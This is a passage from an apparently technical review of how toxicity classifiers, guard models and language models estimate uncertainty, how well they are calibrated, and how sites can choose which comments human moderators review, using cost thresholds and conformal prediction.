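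Oracle-Model Collaborative Accuracy (OC-Acc) is the accuracy of the classifier and moderator together. A final decision is correct in three cases:

- The classifier was right and nobody reviewed the comment.
- The classifier was right and the moderator confirmed its decision.
- The classifier was wrong and the moderator corrected it.

The first two cases together make up the classifier's own accuracy. The third has a probability equal to the review fraction times the share of reviewed comments that were wrong. Adding them gives:

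OC-Acc = accuracy + (review fraction × review efficiency)

Suppose a site receives 10,000 news comments and uses the plain model, which gets 372 of them wrong. A moderator reviews 2% of the comments, or 200, with a review efficiency of 0.40. The moderator corrects 80 errors and 292 remain, so the combined accuracy is 0.9628 + 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.9708. If the moderator had picked 200 comments at random, only about 7 of them would have been wrong.

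Review efficiency has to fall once moderators review more comments than the classifier gets wrong. At a review fraction of 20%, the moderator in this example reads 2,000 comments. Even if these include all 372 errors, review efficiency is only 0.19.

The formula assumes that the moderator always agrees with the label in the dataset. Real moderators don't, and the most uncertain comments are often those on which people disagree. If moderators decide a share m of the reviewed comments wrongly, the gain shrinks to:

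review fraction × (review efficiency − m)

With m = 0.25, the moderator in the example gets 50 of the 200 reviewed comments wrong, and accuracy rises to only 0.9658. If m were above 0.40, review would make the results worse, at least by the dataset's labels. Kivlichan and colleagues mention testing with real moderators as future work.

OC-Acc also depends on the threshold and, like ordinary accuracy, can be misleadingly high when toxic comments are rare. The study therefore prefers OC-AUROC and OC-AUPRC. To calculate them, the tester chooses the comments for review once, then varies the threshold as for ordinary AUROC and AUPRC. At each threshold, the moderator corrects any wrong labels the classifier gave the reviewed comments.

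### Reviewing by uncertainty or by toxicity

Many sites send moderators the comments with the highest toxicity scores. Kivlichan and colleagues compared this with sending the comments whose score p is closest to 0.5, where p(1 − p) is highest.

Reviewing by uncertainty gave a higher OC-AUROC at every review fraction, on both Wikipedia and the news comments. Kivlichan and colleagues summarize the advantage as about 0.01 in OC-AUROC, about 0.05 in OC-AUPRC and more than 30 percentage points in review efficiency. On Wikipedia, changing the review order improved OC-AUROC more than any change of method or penalty did.

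At a review fraction of 1%, a 30-point gain in review efficiency raises the site's overall accuracy by only 0.3 points. Review also doesn't make up for the change from Wikipedia to news comments. In the study's plots, OC-AUROC on the news comments stays below 0.88 even when a moderator checks a fifth of them, while BERT has an AUROC of 0.97 on Wikipedia without any review.

A queue sorted by toxicity starts with comments that score close to 1. The classifier is usually right about these, so the moderator mostly confirms its decisions. The classifier flagged the comments further down with less confidence, and more of those are harmless. Reviewing by toxicity therefore becomes more efficient as the review fraction grows, but the moderator corrects only wrongful flags until every flagged comment has been reviewed. A queue sorted by uncertainty starts with the doubtful comments on both sides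 of the threshold, so the moderator also finds some of the missed abuse.

Reviewing by toxicity can therefore find more errors than reviewing by uncertainty when a larger share of comments is reviewed. The table shows where it starts to do so, based on the study's descriptions of its plots for the ordinary penalty.

| Measure | Wikipedia | News comments |
|---|---|---|
| Review efficiency | Briefly, at 2% | 2% |
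| Review effectiveness | About 15% | About 2% |
| OC-Acc | About 10% | 5%, comparing the best models |
| OC-AUROC | Never | Never |
| OC-AUPRC | About 10%, for some models | Never |

For any single model, the crossings on the first three measures must fall at the same review fractions, because all three depend only on how many errors the moderator finds. The crossing for OC-Acc on the news comments is later because it compares two models. Dropout reviewed by uncertainty starts with an accuracy of 0.967 and the SNGP ensemble reviewed by toxicity starts with 0.963, so the ensemble scores higher only after review has made up that difference. The crossings at 10% and 15% on Wikipedia may have a similar cause.

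Kivlichan and colleagues suggest that the crossing comes earlier on the news sites because toxic comments are rarer there. With fewer toxic comments, wrongful flags tend to make up more of the errors, and sorting the queue by toxicity finds those well. With focal loss, the two orders became about equally efficient on the news comments at 2%, and reviewing by toxicity did not become more efficient than the other order.

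To use these results, a site has to know its own review fraction. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulated review on a social network using the moderator numbers that platforms report. Even with the best public models, moderation prevented only 24.5% of exposure to hate speech on average across six languages. Sites with so few moderators probably have small review fractions, where reviewing by uncertainty found more of the classifier's errors.

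Both review orders rely on the same score, so neither helps when the classifier confidently gives a toxic comment a low score. The "lampfish" comment, with a score of 0.03, would be near the end of either queue. Kivlichan and colleagues also expect confident mistakes in the other direction, such as high scores for reclaimed slurs or for replies that condemn abuse. Reviewers would see those mistakes early if they sorted by toxicity but late if they sorted by uncertainty.

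The choice of method made little difference to how many errors the moderator found. The highest OC-AUROC on both sources came from using ensembles trained with focal loss and having the moderator review the most uncertain predictions. Dropout sometimes had the best review efficiency but never the best OC-AUROC, because it was slightly worse at ranking comments by toxicity.

Calibration AUPRC predicted review efficiency better than the Brier score did. With the ordinary penalty and small review fractions, it ranked the five methods in the same order as review efficiency did. On Wikipedia, the SNGP ensemble had the highest Calibration AUPRC of these methods but the worst Brier score. With focal loss, the two rankings matched less closely.

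### Plex and other later tests

Tran and colleagues also trained on Wikipedia comments and tested on Civil Comments, but with T5, a different pretrained language model, in three sizes. Their method, Plex, combines BatchEnsemble with the Gaussian-process output layer from SNGP. They left out spectral normalization because they found that pretrained models already keep different texts far enough apart. They also tested on a subset of Civil Comments made up of comments that mention identities such as religion or sexual orientation. The table gives AUROC.

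| Method and number of parameters | Wikipedia | News comments | News comments that mention identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 77 million | 0.879 | 0.810 | 0.795 |
| Plain, 250 million | 0.888 | 0.820 | 0.806 |
| Plain, 880 million | 0.886 | 0.823 | 0.809 |
| Dropout, 77 million | 0.898 | 0.823 | 0.806 |
| Dropout, 250 million | 0.904 | 0.831 | 0.814 |
| Dropout, 880 million | 0.906 | 0.837 | 0.822 |
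| Plex, 77 million | 0.863 | 0.807 | 0.786 |
| Plex, 250 million | 0.895 | 0.816 | 0.801 |
| Plex, 880 million | 0.890 | 0.816 | 0.805 |

AUROC falls by 0.06 to 0.08 on the news comments, less than half the fall in CoToMoD. Most of the difference comes from T5's lower starting score on Wikipedia. The plain medium-sized T5 scores 0.09 lower than BERT on Wikipedia and 0.04 higher on the news comments, and it isn't clear why a larger model should do so much worse on Wikipedia. The smaller fall is therefore weak evidence that T5 is more robust to the shift.

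Making the plain model eleven times as large raised AUROC on the news comments by only 0.013. Adding dropout raised it about as much without making the model larger. Dropout was the best of the three methods in every column at every size, and it beat five other methods Tran and colleagues tried on the medium-sized model, including a deep ensemble. They suggest that toxicity models should estimate uncertainty inside the network as well as in its last layer, because toxic comments are rare and the labels are noisy. The CoToMoD results support this only in part, since dropout was best there at identifying the model's errors on news comments but not at ranking comments by toxicity.

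Tran and colleagues also write that Plex outperforms the plain model on toxic comments. Plex had a higher AUROC than the plain model on Wikipedia at the two larger sizes. On the news comments, its AUROC was lower at every size, though its calibration score was higher. Plex was designed to be reliable on many tasks without adjustment and did very well on several others, so a method's average over many tasks may not predict its performance on comments well.

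Letting an oracle decide some of the most uncertain comments raised the plain medium-sized model's AUROC from 0.888 to 0.936 on Wikipedia and from 0.820 to 0.860 on the news comments. As in CoToMoD, the model did worse on the news comments with the oracle's help than on Wikipedia without it.

*A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) trains one model to predict both a comment's toxicity and how much raters disagreed about it, rather than changing how the model computes uncertainty. On a version of review efficiency based on F1, the combined model generally, though not always, did better than separate models for the two tasks. Its advantage is in predicting which comments people will dispute, so it addresses data uncertainty more directly than it addresses the unfamiliar vocabulary of a new site.

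## Language models as toxicity classifiers

The classifiers in the CoToMoD test all learned from labeled comments. A large language model can classify comments without that training, because a site can describe toxicity in a written prompt and ask whether a comment fits the description. Guard models are language models that developers have fine-tuned to check whether messages to and from a chatbot break a safety policy. Both kinds produce text, so a tester first has to obtain a toxicity score from them.

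### Getting a probability from a language model

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a number z for every token it knows, and tokens with a higher z are more likely to come next. If the prompt asks whether a comment is toxic and requires the answer "Yes" or "No", the tester can compare the numbers for those two tokens:

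score = e^(z_Yes) / (e^(z_Yes) + e^(z_No))

This equals the sigmoid of z_Yes − z_No, so the difference plays the same role as f(x) in an ordinary classifier and can be temperature-scaled the same way. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.45 and "No" has 0.15, the score is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. The remaining 0.40 is spread over other tokens, some of which may be variants of the same answer, such as "yes" in lower case. *Granite Guardian* (2024), which describes IBM's guard model, therefore adds up the probabilities of the likely tokens that contain "yes" and of those that contain "no" before comparing the two totals. If the lower-case "yes" has a probability of 0.15, the score becomes 0.60/0.75, or 0.80.

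Some companies don't reveal token probabilities. The tester can then ask the model to write down a probability, or its confidence in its answer. A confidence of 0.90 in the answer "not toxic" means a toxicity score of 0.10. Models tend to be asked for round numbers, which produces many ties. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a finer measure for models whose token probabilities are available. It has the model begin its confidence with "0." and averages over the ten digits d that could come next:

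confidence = Σ P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05)

If the next digit is 8 with probability 0.6 and 9 with probability 0.4, the confidence is 0.89.

A tester can also ask the model the same question several times, or word it in several ways, and measure how much the answers vary. Five yes-or-no answers can split only 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so this measure also gives many comments the same uncertainty score.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared these signals on six general-purpose language models, using about 1,400 texts, half of them harmful, from seven safety datasets. One dataset was ToxiGen, and most of the others contain messages to or from chatbots. The table gives ECE, which here compares confidence with accuracy, and the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is lower when the signal better separates errors from correct decisions.

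| Model | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated confidence | Area, token probability | Area, stated confidence | Area, agreement of five answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.126 | 0.088 | 0.048 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 | 0.105 | 0.082 | 0.097 | 0.163 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.195 | 0.086 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.190 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.197 | 0.166 | 0.137 | 0.152 | 0.232 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | 0.040 | 0.246 | 0.305 | 0.304 |
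| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.368 | 0.189 | 0.300 | 0.329 | 0.427 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated for every model, but token probability was better at ranking the errors. A site that wants to sort a review queue should therefore prefer token probabilities if it can get them, since poor calibration is easier to correct later than a poor ranking.

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) describes earlier studies that disagree on which signal is better calibrated, and shows that the result can depend on how researchers compare the signals, even when the answers are the same. The result also depends on language. On exam questions in African languages, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) measured an ECE of 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.43 for token probability, while the two were about equal in English. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends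 that researchers state which signal they test in every evaluation.

The prompt can matter more than the choice of signal. Hu's prompt offered two options, (A) to flag a text and (B) to leave it. When Hu swapped the letters, OLMo-2-7B went from missing 80% of the immoral actions in a dataset of moral judgments to missing 2%, while its false positive rate rose from 3% to 73%. Rewording the instruction usually had a smaller effect. Because a language model's toxicity score depends on both the model and the prompt, a team that edits the prompt has to test again.

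### When the training data are unknown

A prompted language model has no single training source like BERT's Wikipedia comments, and its developer may keep the training data private. Testers then can't tell which comments are in-domain and which are out-of-domain, so they can't clearly interpret a drop in AUROC from one source to another.

Civil Comments has been public for years, and its labels appear in tasks that developers use to train models to follow instructions. *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection* (2024) lists some from Natural Instructions, a public collection. In three of them, the model must predict Civil Comments labels, and others use Jigsaw, HatEval and HateXplain. A model trained on these tasks and then tested on Civil Comments has already seen some of the dataset's comments with their labels.

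Searching the training data for the test comments, as Shubeli and colleagues did for OLMo, works only if those data are public. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) instead examines how a model responds when its prompt includes examples from a dataset, and reports several likely cases of contamination in open models. Closed models are harder to check. One method hides informative words in a test item and asks the model to guess them. But *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) points out that nobody knows which of the tested models had seen the items, so the method's detection rate is also unknown. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is new to a model.

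A tester can still compare several systems on the same comments, as BOSS did with prompted models, but should report that the overlap between those comments and the systems' training data is unknown.

### An audit on Civil Comments

In October 2026, Yadav published an audit of a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities instead of text. The paper calls the model System One and doesn't name the product. Scoring a comment costs about $0.000025, so Yadav could run the model on all 142,658 comments in the sample described earlier, which overrepresents comments that divided raters.

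System One received no labeled examples and reached an AUROC of 0.79, between a simple list of toxic words (0.71) and the trained word-frequency model (0.91). Its scores were much too high. Comments that it scored at 0.97 had an average rater fraction of 0.49. Its ECE, measured against rater fractions, was 0.25 on the whole sample and 0.33 on the randomly chosen comments. Isotonic regression lowered the ECE on the randomly chosen comments to 0.13. A correction fitted and tested on the same mix of comments should bring ECE close to zero, so Yadav probably fitted it on the whole sample, where disputed comments are more common.

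Yadav then compared System One with 14 large reasoning models on 56 comments. The calibration figures are based on different signals, because the reasoning models' probabilities were stated, while System One's came directly from its output.

| Models | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 (five models) | 0.855–0.905 | 0.050–0.115 | 0.133–0.175 |
| Claude (four models) | 0.841–0.892 | 0.076–0.189 | 0.175–0.236 |
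| Gemini 3 (three models) | 0.846–0.883 | 0.072–0.110 | 0.161–0.188 |
| MAI-code-1.1-flash | 0.873 | 0.127 | 0.181 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.840 | 0.128 | 0.203 |
| System One | 0.829 | 0.155 | 0.162 |

System One had the lowest AUROC, but only its difference from the best model, GPT-5.6-sol, was statistically significant (95% interval 0.002 to 0.161). Yadav warns that the non-significant differences don't show that the models are equally good. The test has only 33 toxic and 23 non-toxic comments, which is too few to rank the models. With that sample, a standard formula gives System One's AUROC a 95% interval of roughly 0.72 to 0.94, which includes the scores of all 14 large models. The results do suggest that a higher price doesn't guarantee better calibration, since two of the Claude models had a higher ECE than System One.

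The third comparison used 435 comments, half of them toxic, and included classifiers built for moderation. HateBERT is a version of BERT with extra training on abusive text. Yadav fine-tuned it on Civil Comments.

| System | Type | Trained on Civil Comments? | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify, Civil Comments version | Toxicity classifier | Yes | 0.973 | 0.129 |
| Perspective | Toxicity classifier | Yes | 0.954 | 0.088 |
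| HateBERT, fine-tuned | Toxicity classifier | Yes | 0.947 | 0.152 |
| Detoxify, Wikipedia version | Toxicity classifier | No | 0.881 | 0.240 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Guard model | Unknown | 0.833 | 0.242 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | Guard model | Unknown | 0.816 | 0.165 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General language model | Unknown | 0.808 | 0.154 |
| System One | General decision model | Unknown | 0.785 | 0.166 |
| WildGuard 7B | Guard model | Unknown | 0.719 | 0.277 |
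| Granite Guardian 2B | Guard model | Unknown | 0.589 | 0.123 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Guard model | Unknown | 0.574 | 0.433 |

Koh and colleagues recommend comparing a classifier trained on another source with one trained on the test source, using the same test comments. The two versions of Detoxify allow this comparison. The Wikipedia version puts 12% of pairs of toxic and non-toxic comments in the wrong order, and the Civil Comments version 3%. This gap of 9 percentage points probably overstates the effect of the shift, because the Civil Comments version may have been trained on the test comments. The versions may also differ in more than their training data.

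The Wikipedia version reached an AUROC of 0.88, well above the 0.78 that Kivlichan and colleagues report for BERT on news comments, even though Yadav's sample was probably harder. This is another reason to be cautious about the 0.78 figure.

The three systems trained on Civil Comments lead the table partly because the test is in-domain for them. But the Wikipedia version of Detoxify, which lacks that advantage, also ranked comments better than both general models and all five guard models. A small classifier trained for roughly the right task can therefore beat much larger models under distribution shift. The table doesn't include the large reasoning models, whose scores on the 56 comments aren't comparable with the scores shown here.

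### Guard models and their calibration

Three of the five guard models did poorly on Yadav's comments, two of them barely better than chance. Yadav argues that this is because guard models learn to detect clear policy violations, while Civil Comments labels depend on how many readers find a comment rude. *FlexGuard* (2026) similarly argues that most guard models adapt poorly to stricter or looser standards because they treat moderation as a yes-or-no question. Granite Guardian has a low ECE, but its AUROC of 0.59 means that its scores contain little information about which comments are toxic.

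Hu tested four guard models on clearer cases, for example leaving out ToxiGen statements with middling toxicity ratings. The table's last column repeats Yadav's results for comparison.

| Model | Harmless texts flagged | Harmful texts missed | ECE | AUROC on Yadav's comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 | 0.72 |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 | — |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 | 0.57 |
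| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 | 0.82 |
| Six general models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 | — |

WildGuard did well on Hu's texts, while ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful ones. On Yadav's comments, ShieldGemma was clearly better, so a site can't choose a guard model for comments from its results on chatbot messages. WildGuard and Aegis had trained on data that overlap with part of Hu's test. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so the model missed many harmful texts of other types. In the developers' own tests, reported in *ShieldGemma* (2024), the 9B model scored 4.3 F1 points higher than WildGuard. The developers acknowledge that their comparison with GPT-4 favored their models, which had trained on data similar to the test data.

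The general models also differed widely from one another, which their average doesn't show. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless texts, and OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful ones. The harmless texts that Llama flagged include a ToxiGen statement about coming out to one's parents.

In the earlier paper *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured the calibration of nine guard models on 12 sets of chatbot prompts and replies. They computed probabilities from tokens such as "safe" and "unsafe", and compared this confidence with accuracy. Average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 14% to 29% on prompts and from 11% to 28% on replies. Six of the nine models tended to be overconfident. For several of them, most predictions had a confidence above 90%.

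Calibration was worse on jailbreak prompts, which people or programs write to get around a chatbot's safety rules. The six models that can classify prompts had an average ECE of 21% on the ordinary sets and 51% on the jailbreak set, but their ECE on replies hardly changed. Liu and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks change the prompts more than the replies.

Poor calibration on jailbreaks can also come from underconfidence. WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% on these prompts but an ECE of 34.9%. With an F1 that high, it can have misclassified at most about 13% of them, so overconfidence can explain at most about 13 points of the ECE. If both figures are right, the rest must come from correct decisions that WildGuard made with low confidence.

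Liu and colleagues tried three corrections. For temperature scaling, they fitted one temperature per model on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and used it on all the other sets. This lowered average ECE only from 21.1% to 20.5% on prompts and from 21.3% to 19.8% on replies.

Contextual calibration needs no labels. The tester gives the model a blank input and divides the odds of "unsafe" for each real input by the odds for the blank one. The first Llama Guard gave a blank prompt a 24.5% chance of being unsafe, or odds of 0.32. Dividing by those odds raises a real prompt's odds from 0.67 to 2.05, and so its score from 0.40 to 0.67. Unlike temperature scaling, this correction can change the model's decision. It lowered average ECE on prompts for five of the six models, though usually by less than 3 points.

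Contextual calibration raised WildGuard's ECE from 14.4% to 24.1%. WildGuard gave a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplied the odds of "unsafe" by 199 for every prompt. Even a prompt with an original score of 0.01 would have risen to 0.67. Contextual calibration also made most models worse on replies. The third method, batch calibration, uses the model's average output on the new data instead of its output on a blank input. It usually raised ECE on prompts, probably because some of the sets contain mostly or only harmful prompts, and the method corrects for the resulting high average as if it were a bias in the model.

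Hu got much better results from temperature scaling, which reduced ECE for the six general models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The best temperature for Llama-3.1-8B was 9.0, which turns a score of 0.99 into 0.62. But Hu fitted each temperature on half of the texts and tested it on the other half, and both halves came from the same seven datasets. The two studies used different models, but the difference between their results fits the earlier evidence on corrections under distribution shift.

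### Rater disagreement and costly decisions

Yadav also tested whether System One was uncertain about the comments that divided raters, by measuring how well an uncertainty score picked out the quarter of comments with the most disagreement. The uncertainty score was the closeness of the toxicity score to 0.5, and its AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than chance. For example, System One gave a toxicity score of 0.96 to a comment that begins "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain", although only 59% of raters called it toxic.

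Yadav got a better uncertainty signal by asking more questions about each comment. Besides toxicity, System One estimated the probability that the comment was severely toxic, obscene, threatening, insulting, sexually explicit or an attack on an identity. The uncertainty score is the average entropy of these six answers. Yadav calls it a spread, but it measures how close each answer is to 0.5, not how much the answers differ.

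Suppose a sarcastic remark has a toxicity score of 0.96, which is far from 0.5. If the answers are 0.6 for "insulting", 0.3 each for "obscene" and "severely toxic", and 0.02 for the other three questions, the average entropy is 0.53 bits. For a comment with 0.02 on all six questions, it is only 0.14 bits. On the full sample, average entropy detected disagreement with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.70 for the word-frequency model's confidence.

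The choice of questions mattered. Three other questions, about sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targets a person, gave an AUROC of only 0.52, and every set of three from the original six did better. Those six match the categories that Civil Comments raters used, which may help explain why they predict the raters' disagreement so well.

The extra questions did not help every model. This table gives the AUROC for detecting disagreement on the 435 comments.

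| System | Closeness to 0.5 | Six questions |
|---|---|---|
| System One | 0.562 | 0.607 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.582 | 0.663 |
| Detoxify, Wikipedia version | 0.645 | 0.605 |
| Perspective | 0.748 | 0.681 |
| Detoxify, Civil Comments version | 0.773 | 0.741 |

The six questions improved the result for the two general models but worsened it for all three toxicity classifiers, whose scores already reflected disagreement better. System One's gain was much smaller here than on the full sample. On 7,599 comments from a hate-speech dataset, System One still classified well, with an AUROC of 0.81, but the six questions no longer detected disagreement (0.52). Yadav attributes this to the change from toxicity to hate speech, which the questions didn't fit.

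Disagreement between raters is also a poor guide to which decisions are expensive to leave to the software. Yadav set the cost of leaving up a toxic comment at 5, the cost of removing a harmless one at 1, and the cost of a human review at 0.5. If a fraction r of raters call a comment toxic, the expected costs are:

leave up: 5r

remove: 1 − r

review: 0.5

When raters split evenly, removing the comment has a loss of 0.5, the same as reviewing it, so a review gains nothing. A review reduces the loss most, by 0.33, at r = 1/6, where leaving the comment up and removing it both have a loss of 0.83. The most valuable comments to review are therefore ones that most raters would accept.

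Yadav sent comments to review in different orders and averaged the penalty for errors over all review fractions. Random order gave 0.546, and ordering with perfect knowledge of the penalties gave 0.417. Ordering by the six-question score was hardly better than random, at 0.542. Ordering by closeness to 0.5 gave 0.504, about a third of the possible improvement over random. It beat the six-question score in 12 of 15 combinations of penalties, all except the three in which missed abuse was penalized only twice as heavily as a wrongful removal.

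This success was largely a coincidence. System One's scores were so inflated that a score of 0.5 corresponded to a rater fraction of about 0.24, which is near 1/6. Sorting by closeness to 0.5 therefore happened to put comments near the most valuable point first. After Yadav corrected the scores with isotonic regression, sorting by closeness to 0.5 did worse than random, at 0.554, while sorting by closeness to 1/6 gave 0.504 again. A site with calibrated scores should calculate the expected cost of each automatic decision, because sorting by closeness to 0.5 could fail with other costs or another model.

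Detecting disagreement is still useful if a site wants people to decide contested cases, but it doesn't make the classifier's own decisions on those cases more accurate. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) compared three ways of training on HateXplain, using majority labels, each label's share of the votes, or a separate output for each annotator. The version with separate outputs was suitably uncertain about posts that annotators split between "hate" and "offensive", but neither alternative classified those posts more accurately than training on majority labels. In 73% of pairs of annotators who chose different labels, both highlighted much the same words as their reason, which suggests that they saw the same evidence but applied different thresholds.

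## Deciding which comments people should review

A site can leave a comment up, remove it, or have a person check it. If the toxicity score p is an accurate probability, the site can choose the option with the lowest expected loss.

### Thresholds from costs

Let C_fn be the cost of leaving up a toxic comment (a false negative) and C_fp the cost of removing a harmless one (a false positive). The expected costs of the two automatic actions are:

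leave up: C_fn × p

remove: C_fp × (1 − p)

Removing a comment does less expected harm than leaving it up when p, the probability that it is toxic, is above C_fp / (C_fn + C_fp). Here C_fp is the harm of removing a harmless comment and C_fn is the harm of missing a toxic one. If missing a toxic comment is three times as bad as removing a harmless one, the threshold is 1 / (3 + 1) = 0.25.

Suppose a person can check a comment at a cost of C_h and always decides correctly. The site should send a comment to the reviewer when leaving it up and removing it both have an expected cost above C_h, which happens when p is between C_h/C_fn and 1 − C_h/C_fp. With C_h = 0.3, the site leaves up comments that score below 0.1, removes those that score above 0.7 and reviews the rest. Review reduces the expected cost most at p = 0.25, where either automatic action has an expected cost of 0.75. If a review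 cost more than 0.75, no comment would be worth checking.

These limits are right only if the scores are calibrated to the site's base rate. Suppose 2.5% of a news site's comments are toxic, but the site uses scores calibrated on Wikipedia comments, where the base rate is 9.6%. If nothing else differs, the true odds that a comment is toxic are 0.24 times the odds implied by its score.

| Score | True probability on the news site | What the site does | What it should do |
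|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.06 | Review | Leave up |
| 0.50 | 0.19 | Review | Review |
| 0.80 | 0.49 | Remove | Review |
| 0.95 | 0.82 | Remove | Remove |

The site wastes reviews on comments that score between 0.10 and 0.32, and removes comments between 0.70 and 0.91 that a person should have read. The sarcastic "Brilliant edit, genius" remark, which scored 0.80, is one of these. Removing it has an expected loss of 0.51, compared with 0.30 for a review. If the scores instead assume too low a base rate, the site leaves abuse online. For example, if they assume 2.5% but the true rate is 9.6%, a comment that scores 0.05 has an 18% chance of being toxic, and the site leaves it up at an expected loss of 0.54.

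### Asking users what mistakes cost

This example uses invented values for how bad each outcome is, and a real site needs a source for real ones. In *How do you feel?*, Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023) asked social media users to rate a fictional platform's decisions on 40 tweets. Participants could give any number, so they could rate one decision as twice as bad as another. The table shows the rescaled ratings from the 68 people in the main study who used this scale.

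| Platform's decision | Rating |
|---|---|
| Leaves up a harmless post | +36.3 |
| Catches a hateful post | +18.2 |
| Passes a post to a moderator | −4.8 |
| Treats a harmless post as hateful | −16.7 |
| Misses a hateful post | −28.1 |

Participants rated missing a hateful post as worse than wrongly acting on a harmless one, although Lammerts and colleagues state the reverse in their discussion. If we use the three negative ratings as penalties, the site should leave up posts scoring below 0.17, remove those above 0.71 and review the rest. The rating for review reflects only how bad users find waiting while a possibly hateful post stays visible. It excludes moderators' pay and the harm they suffer from reading abuse. Participants also disagreed about this rating more than chance would predict, so its value of −4.8 is rough.

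Lammerts and colleagues then used the ratings to choose a confidence cutoff for three hate-speech classifiers, all trained on one collection of tweets. When they assigned a positive value to the classifiers' correct decisions, accepting almost all decisions scored best. But this calculation left out the value of moderators' correct decisions, so it understated the benefit of review. When they valued correct decisions at zero, the best cutoffs sent 20% to 32% of tweets from the same collection to moderators, and the classifiers were 92% to 93% accurate on the rest.

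With the assigned costs, the classifiers were of almost no use on tweets from another collection, where the best cutoffs meant sending 98% or more to moderators. The classifiers got about 36% of these tweets wrong. Even if all the errors had been the lower-cost kind, an automatic decision would have cost about 6 on average, more than the 4.8 for a review.

### When reviewers can take only a fixed number

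In selective prediction, also called selective classification, the classifier decides only if its confidence is above a cutoff and otherwise abstains, leaving the decision to a person. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to a 1957 paper on character recognition.

Suppose the moderators can read 400 of a site's 10,000 daily comments, but 900 comments score between 0.1 and 0.7. The site should send them the 400 for which the cheaper automatic action has the highest expected cost. This is the same as raising the assumed cost of a review until only 400 comments qualify:

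| Assumed review cost | Leave up | Review | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Below 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.70 | Above 0.70 |
| 0.45 | Below 0.15 | 0.15 to 0.55 | Above 0.55 |
| 0.60 | Below 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.40 | Above 0.40 |
| 0.75 | Below 0.25 | None | Above 0.25 |

The site can find the limits of the review range from the scores of recent comments, without labels. It has to recalculate the limits often, because a change in the comments can put more or fewer of them in that range. If both kinds of error are equally bad, reviewing comments in this order is the same as sorting them by how close their scores are to 0.5, which Kivlichan and colleagues found better than sorting by toxicity.

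Teams can easily overestimate how many comments they can read. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau and colleagues assume that a moderator reviews 100 short tweets an hour and that three people check each tweet. At that rate, a team can finish checking about 270 tweets per moderator in an eight-hour shift. They estimate that reviewing the 1% of tweets that a classifier flags would catch only 20% to 40% of hateful tweets in most of the languages and countries they studied. Reviewing 10% would catch 70% to 90% in most of them, but only 40% in Turkish.

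A site may also want a guarantee about the error rate of the decisions it leaves to the classifier. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) describes a way to get one. The team starts with a high confidence cutoff, measures the classifier's error rate on labeled comments above it, and calculates the upper end of a confidence interval for that rate. It then lowers the cutoff step by step, as long as the upper end stays within the error rate it will accept. At the same observed error rate, a smaller sample gives a much higher upper end. For a one-sided 95% interval, the upper end is 2.9% with 20 errors in 1,000 comments and 6.2% with 2 errors in 100.

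This guarantee covers overall accuracy, which is a poor measure of performance when toxic comments are rare. Moderators who worry about missed abuse need a limit on errors for toxic comments specifically.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that use labeled examples to turn any model's score into a decision rule with a guaranteed error rate. Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate it with a rule that flags at most 10% of non-toxic comments. A team can build such a rule in four steps:

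1. Collect n non-toxic comments that the classifier did not see in training. These are the calibration comments.
2. Run the classifier on them and sort their scores from lowest to highest.
3. Take the score at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold. With 999 comments, this is the 900th lowest score.
4. Flag every new comment that scores above the threshold.

This works because a new non-toxic comment from the same source as the 999 is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions when all the scores are sorted together. The rule flags it only if it lands in the top 100, so the probability is 10%. This probability doesn't depend on how good the classifier is. A classifier that gave random scores would also flag 10% of non-toxic comments, but it would catch only 10% of toxic ones.

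Angelopoulos and Bates applied the rule to Detoxify's scores for Wikipedia comments in several languages, and it caught 70% of the toxic comments. The rule missed a French comment that compared the effect of someone's speech to a rabbit's fart on an oilcloth. It wrongly flagged an Italian complaint that Wikipedia is "ridiculous" for a free encyclopedia.

The 10% false-positive rate is an average over possible sets of calibration comments. With 999 calibration comments, the true rate for a given threshold will usually be between 8% and 12%, and with 99 it will usually be between 5% and 17%. A 10% limit is also too loose for automatic removal. If 2.5% of comments are toxic, the rule would flag 975 harmless comments and 175 toxic ones out of every 10,000. The team could use the rule to fill a review queue, or set a stricter limit and accept that it will miss more abuse.

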